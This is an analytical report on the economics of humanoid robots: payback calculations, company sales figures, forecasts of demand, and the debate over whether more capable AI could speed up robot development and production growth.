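A warehouse owner who wants to automate a job can usually choose among several machines, so a humanoid has to be a better choice than both the worker and the best alternative machine.

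| Option | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Varied work, small volumes, low wages | Hard to recruit in some places |
| Fixed robot arm | One task repeated all day | Needs engineering for each new task |
| Wheeled robot with arms | Several stations on a flat floor | Can't use stairs |
| Redesigned workplace | Large, stable volumes | High initial cost and disruption |
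| Walking humanoid | Several tasks in a building made for people | Expensive, slow, and can fall over |

At GXO, the humanoid robot Digit lifts totes from mobile robots onto conveyors. Mobile robots with powered rollers on top could pass the totes straight across, which would remove the need for a humanoid. But GXO would have to replace equipment that already works, and a humanoid could move to another job if the layout changed.

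UBTech's customers have mostly chosen non-humanoid robots for logistics. In the first half of 2026, the company earned 137 million yuan from non-humanoid logistics robots. Some factory humanoids that move boxes may be counted in the "sector-tailored" category instead, but the gap between humanoid and non-humanoid sales is still large.

Unitree's four-legged robots also compete strongly with humanoids for inspection work. Gasgoo reports that power, oil and steel companies already use them in substations, chemical parks and coal mines. Unitree sold 23,037 four-legged robots in 2025, at an average of about 30,000 yuan each across all models. Its average humanoid cost 166,000 yuan, more than five times as much. An inspection robot rarely needs hands, so arms would often add cost but little value.

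Humanoids have the best chance of selling where no single task fills the day. If a site has four tasks that each take two hours, four fixed arms would stand idle most of the time, while one humanoid could do all four tasks. But the robot must be able to learn each task without much new engineering. McKinsey's *Japan's $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* estimates that integrating a general-purpose robot into a factory takes weeks to months, though this could eventually shrink to days or hours.

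### A warehouse example

Suppose a warehouse considers a humanoid on these terms:

- The robot costs $80,000, within the current Chinese price range for industrial models, and installation costs $20,000.
- It lasts five years. New hands, other repairs and electricity cost $10,000 a year.
- It works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, at half a person's speed. It therefore does 2,000 hours of human work.
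- One person supervises ten robots, which takes 400 hours a year for each robot.

The robot saves 2,000 − 400 = 1,600 hours of labour a year. If an hour of labour costs the employer w dollars, the yearly saving is 1,600w − 10,000 dollars.

| Labour cost per hour | Yearly saving | Payback time | Result over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$2,000 | never | −$110,000 |
| $12 | $9,200 | 10.9 years | −$54,000 |
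| $18.75 | $20,000 | 5 years | $0 |
| $30 | $38,000 | 2.6 years | +$90,000 |

Below $6.25 an hour, the robot costs more to run than it saves, so the warehouse would lose money even if the robot were free. Between $6.25 and $18.75, the robot saves money each year but wears out before those savings cover its purchase price. Above $18.75, it makes a profit.

Longcheer pays its workers 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or roughly $5 an hour, excluding social insurance. A purchase subsidy could persuade a Chinese employer paying that wage to buy a robot, but not to keep using it.

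The next table gives the labour cost at which the robot breaks even over five years, for different speeds and prices.

| Robot and installation | Half speed | Three quarters | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $18.75 | $11.54 | $8.33 |
| $50,000 | $12.50 | $7.69 | $5.56 |
| $25,000 | $9.38 | $5.77 | $4.17 |

Doubling the robot's speed helps more than halving its price. At $5 an hour, even a full-speed robot must cost no more than about $40,000 with installation to break even, unless upkeep also becomes cheaper. The example leaves out interest and the cost of stopping other workers when the robot fails, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

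The same arithmetic casts doubt on UBTech's statement that a robot working ten hours a day at half a worker's output pays for itself in about two years. Even if it worked every day of the year, the robot would replace only 3,650 hours of labour in that time. At UBTech's average 2025 price of $109,000, each of those hours would have to be worth about $30, before counting repairs or supervision. If labour cost $5 an hour, the robot could cost no more than about $18,000.

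The speed in that statement may also be overstated. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. MERICS describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms so far as pilots and concept tests.

### Why some forecasters are cautious

Interact Analysis's forecast of a commercial turning point in 2032 depends on several conditions. AI models must let robots work reliably on their own, and the robots must become efficient enough to be worth buying. Hardware must last longer and vary less between units. Buyers also need safety standards, certification and insurance, which cheaper parts and better AI would not directly provide.

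Interact Analysis expects much of the demand to depend on policy even after 2032. It forecasts that China will take more than 65% of the humanoids shipped for practical work in 2035, because of government investment, subsidies and purchases by state-owned companies. It expects high labour costs to play a larger part in the United States, which fits the warehouse example, where American wages justify buying a robot but Chinese wages don't. The forecast also implies that a change in Chinese policy could alter the world total more than a large change in robot prices.

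Investors also have reason to worry about supply. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley warned of excessive near-term competition and long-term excess capacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The bank kept its forecast of a billion robots by 2050, so it evidently thinks that excess capacity and a very large market can coexist. In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and warned that near-identical products could flood the market.

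UBTech's plans show how a surplus could arise. The company aims to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, but by Counterpoint's count it shipped only about 4,200 in the first nine months. To sell them all by the end of the year, it would have to ship about 5,800 in the last quarter, up from 3,200 in the third. Any it didn't ship would stay in stock. Unitree is more cautious about capacity. It plans to spend 48% of the money from its share sale on AI models and only 15% on a new factory.

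Overcapacity could help buyers by lowering prices, as it did with solar panels. But unlike a solar panel, a humanoid depends on its maker for replacement hands and software updates, so a warehouse manager might reasonably wait to see which of the 150 companies survive.

### Homes

Doubts about home demand matter most for Bank of America's forecast, which puts 1.9 billion of its 3 billion humanoids in homes. Unitree told investors that consumers do not yet have a firm need for general-purpose robots, apart from certain uses.

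Price is the first obstacle. The Norwegian-founded company 1X rents a household humanoid for $499 a month, Lichtenberg reports. At $30 an hour, the same money would pay a cleaner for about four hours a week. The robot would have to do at least that much housework, although some customers would pay extra for help at any hour or to avoid having a stranger in the house. If 1.9 billion homes paid $499 a month, they would spend about $11 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output. Bank of America's forecast therefore requires robots to become much cheaper as well as better.

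Remote operators can fill gaps in a robot's skills, but they are expensive. Under 1X's plan for its home robot, Neo, staff can guide it through chores it can't yet do alone. If an operator costs $15 an hour, a month's rent for Neo pays for 33 hours of help, or about an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. The service can make money only if most customers need far less help than that.

Operators also make privacy harder to protect. They have to see the room to guide the robot, so they can also see medicines, bank letters and children. An owner can choose when to allow a remote session or keep the robot out of certain rooms, but each restriction reduces the work the robot can do. Safety involves a similar compromise, because a lighter robot is less dangerous but can't lift as much.

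Some home sales have begun. OneRobotics, the Chinese company behind the SwitchBot brand of smart home devices, launched a humanoid home robot called the onero H1 in the first half of 2026. OneRobotics' *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives the launch as the main reason that the company's revenue grew by 126 million yuan ($18 million). This revenue is better evidence of household demand than a waiting list, but developers and shops may have bought some of the robots.

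Households already buy many robots that do one job. UBTech's consumer business, which includes robot vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and pet products, took in 288 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Small humanoids brought in 10% of that, and full-size ones brought in nothing. A general-purpose robot that cleans floors will have to compete with a vacuum cleaner that costs a few hundred dollars, so its value depends on tasks such as laundry and tidying that no cheap machine can do.

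### The case for much larger demand

The usual argument for large sales is that populations are ageing. Lichtenberg adds that American wages in logistics, warehousing and elder care have risen faster than inflation, which makes it easier for a robot to pay for itself. McKinsey mentions care, food service and farming as possible uses in Japan, where labour shortages are severe. It expects the world market for general-purpose robots, including types other than humanoids, to reach $370 billion by 2040, compared with $80 billion for industrial robots.

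McKinsey describes this as growth of around 70% a year from less than $1 billion in 2025. But 15 years of growth at that rate would imply a 2025 market of about $130 million, and Unitree and UBTech together sold more than $240 million worth of humanoids that year. The forecast growth rate must therefore be lower than 70%, though still very high.

Japan's experience also shows that a shortage of workers doesn't guarantee demand for robots. McKinsey reports that Japan fell from first to fifth place in robots per manufacturing worker between 2009 and 2024, even as its population aged. Japanese industry was losing world market share, and a shrinking factory sector needs fewer machines as well as fewer people. Care homes, by contrast, will have more work, but most of it requires safe physical contact, which humanoids can't yet provide.

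Falling prices are a stronger reason to expect a large market, because they could raise demand suddenly. In the warehouse example, a robot that breaks even at $8 an hour isn't worth buying for an employer who pays $5. If improvements lower the break-even wage to $4, the robot becomes worth buying for every similar job that pays $5. Many of the world's factory workers earn wages in this range, so a modest further improvement could open a much larger market than all the earlier improvements combined.

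People also find unplanned uses for cheap robots. As Unitree's average price fell, people began using its robots in boxing matches and synchronised dance shows, which a count of factory jobs would not have included. However, these uses grew partly because the robots were a novelty, and the audience for that novelty is limited.

### Telling lasting demand from trials

A first wave of trial purchases could look very much like the start of mass adoption. If 10,000 companies each bought three humanoids to test, makers would ship 30,000 robots, more than half of all those shipped by September 2026. Sales would then collapse if the tests failed. Shipment totals can't reveal the difference in advance, but other figures can:

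- Repeat orders from the same site, without a subsidy, show that the customer found the first robots worth their cost.
- Rental renewals test demand every month, because the customer can send the robot back.
- Second-hand prices would fall quickly if many buyers had robots that they no longer used.
- Prompt payment suggests that customers have the money and are satisfied with what they received.

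Unitree does well on the last test. At the end of 2025, its customers owed it an amount equal to only 3.6% of the year's revenue. They evidently want its robots, although most want them for research or performances.

Unitree's revenue growth is slowing, however. Revenue from all products more than quadrupled in 2025 but rose by 68% in the first quarter of 2026. In May, the company forecast growth of 36% to 45% for the first half, which implies only 20% to 34% in the second quarter. Unitree attributes the slowdown to a higher starting level, stronger competition and fading excitement about the industry. Lower prices also mean revenue growth can slow while the number of robots sold keeps rising quickly.

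GXO's plan to use Digit in two more warehouses is among the better signs of industrial demand so far. But GXO has yet to make a return on its humanoids, so even this repeat order is partly a bet that the robots will improve.

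## Could more capable AI make the past a poor guide?

More capable AI could make robots develop much faster than earlier technologies did, especially in control software and simulation. If AI could eventually run machines in every kind of physical work, total production might double about once a year. Factory construction, durability tests, safety approval and buyers' habits would probably change much more slowly. In late 2026, AI agents can improve robots' performance on simple laboratory tasks, but no published figures show humanoids speeding up the production of humanoids.

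### The case that history misleads

Industrial robots, electric cars and driverless taxis spread while people did nearly all the research, programming and factory planning. Growth rates from those industries therefore reflect the time it took to hire and train engineers. If AI can do most of that work, forecasts based on the old rates could be far too low.

AI solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, which few people would have predicted a decade earlier. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance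 that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. A forecast that changes this much in three months could change again. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling errors.

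Success in mathematics is also an imperfect guide to robotics, because a computer can check a proof, but developers need physical tests to find out whether a robot's hand will drop a glass.

### How AI could speed up robot development

The first gains from more capable AI are in simulation. Robots often learn to walk there by trial and error, guided by a formula, called a reward, that scores each attempt. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model writes the reward code, trains the robot, examines videos of the results and revises the code. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran such experiments for a four-legged robot and dealt with faults in the simulator's start-up. People still take part, and in one four-legged robot project that the survey covers, researchers directed every round.

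AI agents can also write the software that controls a robot. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 330 simulated and five physical tasks. In the most common set-up, a model writes a control program, runs it, revises it based on what went wrong, and saves useful routines for later tasks. The programs are mostly ordinary code that calls existing tools for recognising objects and calculating joint angles. Almost none use a model trained on robot movements, so some skills may need far less robot data than Goldberg's 100,000-year comparison implies.

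The physical tasks were simple, such as stacking blocks and standing a cup upright. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with programs it had written in advance and 88% when it chose the movements live. But the median live attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for a program. The robots also did worse on new scenes that people had arranged than in the agents' own practice. Saved routines did help other models. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 46.9% to 60.6% when it could use routines from a different model. A robot maker could copy this kind of improvement to its whole fleet once it had tested the code.

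In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues, including Goldberg, had coding agents run experiments on real two-armed robots. With human feedback, the agents first built routines that reset the objects and judge whether an attempt succeeded. They then reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Each trial allowed eight retries, so if the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 40% per attempt would be enough to reach 99%.

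Two of the three agents that learned to push a block into place in simulation failed at the same task on a real robot. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to solve it from about five hours to two. The speed-up was only 2.5-fold partly because the robots stood idle while the agents wrote code and read each other's results. Faster AI would reduce that idle time, but the robots would still need time to move.

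The largest speed-ups come from work that is almost entirely programming. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to program a four-legged robot by itself. Claude finished four tasks, including connecting to the robot's camera, in under ten minutes. In August 2025, the faster of two human teams had taken three hours to do them, even with help from an older Claude. But Claude couldn't control the robot precisely enough to fetch a beach ball, and none of the tasks involved low-level control of the joints.

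There is less evidence for the later steps. An AI system could compare thousands of robot hand designs in simulation before anyone built one. It could then lay out a production line, program the machines and look for alternative suppliers. Ilie and colleagues write that researchers still need to find out how well models can design robotic systems.

### How fast could production grow?

Some estimates assume only that robots become useful, while others assume that robots and AI do all the work of producing more robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, takes the first approach. In its scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work, and human engineers and workers run the expansion.

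Denain and Rivière's historical cases include American tank production, which was growing 2.6-fold a year before wartime mobilisation and 4.5-fold afterwards. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They also estimated how soon makers could build factories and obtain precision gearboxes. They conclude that makers could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 million to 10 million is plausible. Even the lower range is above the 2030 forecasts of Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. If useful robots arrived by 2028, production limits alone would not prevent those forecasts from coming true.

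Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* considers converting the world's car factories to make robots. The factories make about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg, as much as about 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg. Todd assumes that half of the capacity would survive conversion, which gives roughly 1 billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Without car factories, output that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. Starting from the roughly 54,000 robots that makers may ship in 2026, it would take about 14 years.

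Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A billion humanoids would need 25 billion to 35 billion motorised joints, which car factories don't produce. A reader with knowledge of manufacturing told Todd that suppliers usually limit output more than the final factory does, and that scaling up robots would take 20 years. The calculation also assumes that every car factory in the world is converted to make robots, which would end car production.

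*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, bases its argument about robot growth on profits. A robot that earns 200% of its cost each year pays for itself in six months. If owners spent all the earnings on more robots, and factories could supply them, the number of robots would double within months.

Binder's estimate covers the whole economy. He used American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed that robots and AI replace all the workers. Today, building more factories brings little benefit without people to work in them. An automated economy could make its own workers, so it could put most of its output into further growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the same project, estimates that with 2017 production methods and current operating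 hours, output would grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year and double every 15 months. If machines run day and night, the rate rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to 10.5 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows production methods to adapt and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes few of the machines that an automated one needs. *Part 2* estimates that energy production would take 4.3 years to double, or 2.4 years if machines ran day and night. If factories also took about half a year to build, doubling would take about four years even with machines running day and night. If machines ran day and night and factories took no time to build, the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. If full automation began in 2030, the United States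 alone would have more robots by 2035 than the 13 million humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts for the world.

But many of them would not be humanoids. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of all sizes. Better AI would also make these machines easier to program, which would remove part of the humanoid's advantage over a fixed arm. An industrial boom could therefore happen even if the humanoid forecasts were too high.

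*Part 2* also casts some doubt on how much converting car factories would help. In its model, reusing existing buildings and machinery brings the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most. Most of those buildings and machines are already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing.

### How much depends on full automation?

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced people who cost $30 an hour. The humanoid in the earlier warehouse example, which cost $100,000 installed and worked at half speed, needed 2.6 years at the same wage. If that $100,000 robot worked at full speed around the clock, without supervision or higher upkeep, it would pay for itself in less than five months. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from what the robot can do, and the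 rest from its price.

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower acceleration because of "weak links", the tasks that still depend on people. In their model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation will proceed.

Binder replies that workers could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This depends on laid-off workers learning the remaining jobs quickly, which would be harder if a warehouse worker had to learn to repair the machines that grind precision gears. Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when the automation would happen. He wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to doing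 everything people can do.

### Robots that build robots

Zaccone and colleagues fitted their adoption curve only to robots from conventional factories. They use a separate equation for a future in which humanoids help to produce more humanoids:

da/dt = a(r·exp(Ka) − δ)

Here a is the number of robots in billions, r is the number of new robots that each existing one adds per year, and δ is the fraction that retire each year. K describes how a robot's contribution changes as the total rises. The number grows without any help from conventional factories if P is greater than 1, where:

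P = (r/δ)·exp(Ka)

If a robot lasts ten years on average, δ is 0.1 a year. With K at zero, growth sustains itself only if r is above 0.1, which means each robot must add more than one replacement over its service life. If robots last only five years, as Goldman's analysts assumed, r must be above 0.2. More durable hands and joints would therefore help as much as faster work.

Growth just above the threshold would still be slow. With a ten-year life and an r of 0.2, each robot adds two more before it retires, and the total grows by 10% a year, doubling in about seven years. To double every year, r would have to be about 0.79, or nearly eight new robots per lifetime.

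K could be negative if a larger fleet had to compete for scarce materials. With an r of 0.2 and a K of −0.5, the number of robots would level off at about 1.4 billion. K could also be positive, perhaps because a large fleet could support more specialised factories. With an r of 0.09 and a K of 0.1, robots couldn't replace themselves until there were more than about 1.05 billion.

No data yet determine r or K. Zaccone and colleagues set r to zero for the years covered by their adoption curve, so shipment figures can't be used to estimate its later value. A measurement would also have to include the whole supply chain, from mines and power stations to chips and final assembly, because a humanoid that tightens screws on another humanoid does only a small part of the work of producing it.

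Suppose a humanoid takes 1,000 hours of labour to build, including suppliers' work, and each robot does 2,000 hours of human work a year. A robot working full-time in the supply chain would then provide enough labour to build two new robots a year. If 5% of all humanoids had such jobs, r would be 0.1, the threshold for robots with a ten-year life. Makers publish neither the labour hours per robot nor the percentage of robots working in the supply chain. Unitree's growing use of outsourced assembly workers suggests that its r is still close to zero.

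### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse four different speeds:

- New research ideas take 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become solid laboratory demonstrations.
- Hype can take an idea from obscurity to the daily business news very quickly.
- Mass adoption of a well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
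- Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

Brooks gives neural networks as an example of slow research. The first computational models of neurons appeared in 1943, about 80 years before today's large language models. For software, he cites the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free version of Unix, until 2012. For hardware, he cites self-driving cars. He heard a talk in 1987 about one that had driven on a motorway near Munich, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars on American roads.

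If humanoids became a well-engineered product in 2030, his third time scale would put mass adoption after 2050. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots in 2050 would then be too early, and humanoids would not reshape the economy until after 2080.

### What faster thinking would speed up least

AI could shorten the research stage the most, but physical steps limit how much time it can save overall. Suppose a new humanoid takes 18 months to design and program, then about 16 months to complete the 10,000-hour durability test that some factories want, while the maker builds its own factory. If AI made the design and programming ten times faster, the total would fall from 34 months to about 18, and even instant design would leave the 16 months of testing. Still, at 18 months per generation, a maker could fit six generations of robots into the nine years to the end of 2035, instead of three.

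Other steps would also resist acceleration:

- **Factories.** According to Denain and Rivière, a new one takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Robots that build day and night could shorten this, but makers would need many such robots first.
- **Mines.** Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so higher costs would do little to slow growth. But a small industry can still cause a long delay if robots can't work without its product.
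- **Safety approval.** Regulators and insurers want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. Binder expects production to move to permissive countries, since the profits would be enormous. This would help factories more than it would help a family whose own government had banned the robot.
- **Buyers' habits.** Brooks writes that some companies wait to see how a technology works for others, while some simply don't want to change. Binder answers that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. But people could try it on devices they already owned, whereas every humanoid customer needs a new machine.

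A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* similarly says that Waymo's technology basically works, but that the company still needs years to build vehicles and obtain permits.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but rarely how hard particular technologies would be to build with its help. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the technology would take to build. For humanoids, a good choice would be a dexterous hand that lasts five years in heavy factory use. An estimate for that hand would be more useful to forecasters than a comparison with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days.

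### Is "this time is different" always a mistake?

A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps from 50 years for the car to 10 years now. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said people made it in all his examples. He thinks people expect an exception only because they want to live in a special time.

It is sensible to start by assuming that the past is still a useful guide. Forecasters in the 1980s thought that robots would soon assemble products, and driverless car companies thought that their software was nearly ready. Both groups had reasons for their forecasts but got the dates wrong.

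The pattern Brooks describes has exceptions. He chose examples that took decades, but the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years during the Second World War. China's stock of industrial robots also grew much faster than Japan's experience in the 1990s would have suggested. And none of the technologies in his examples could do a large share of the research and engineering needed to improve itself. AI is beginning to do this, which is a reason other than wishful thinking to expect faster progress.

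The case that more capable AI will speed up progress is strongest for software and weakest for adoption. A forecaster can reasonably assume that control software will improve faster than in the past, but that durability tests and customers' decisions will take as long as they have historically, until there is evidence that those times have shortened.

### What to watch for

| Observation | Result that favours rapid change | Result that favours Brooks |
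|---|---|---|
| AI research, by the end of 2028 | AI can replace the best human researchers | People still lead most of the work |
| A new factory task | Robots learn it in days, without engineers | Each task takes months, as at Longcheer |
| AI agents' results on real robots | Success on new scenes matches success in practice | A large gap remains |
| Precision gearbox output in 2030 | At least ten times the current level | Four times or less |
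| Human labour per humanoid built | Falls quickly as humanoids take over production jobs | Falls only through ordinary automation |
| Robots in heavy use | Hands and joints last for years | Hands still wear out within a year |

The gearbox figures come from Denain and Rivière. They consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum if demand doesn't surge, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if it does.

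The first row affects how to read the others. If automated AI researchers arrive when Lifland and colleagues predict and humanoids are still mostly in pilots in 2031, that will be strong evidence for Brooks's view that physical work and adoption determine how fast humanoids are deployed. If those AI researchers don't arrive, slow progress in humanoids will show little about what more capable AI could have done.
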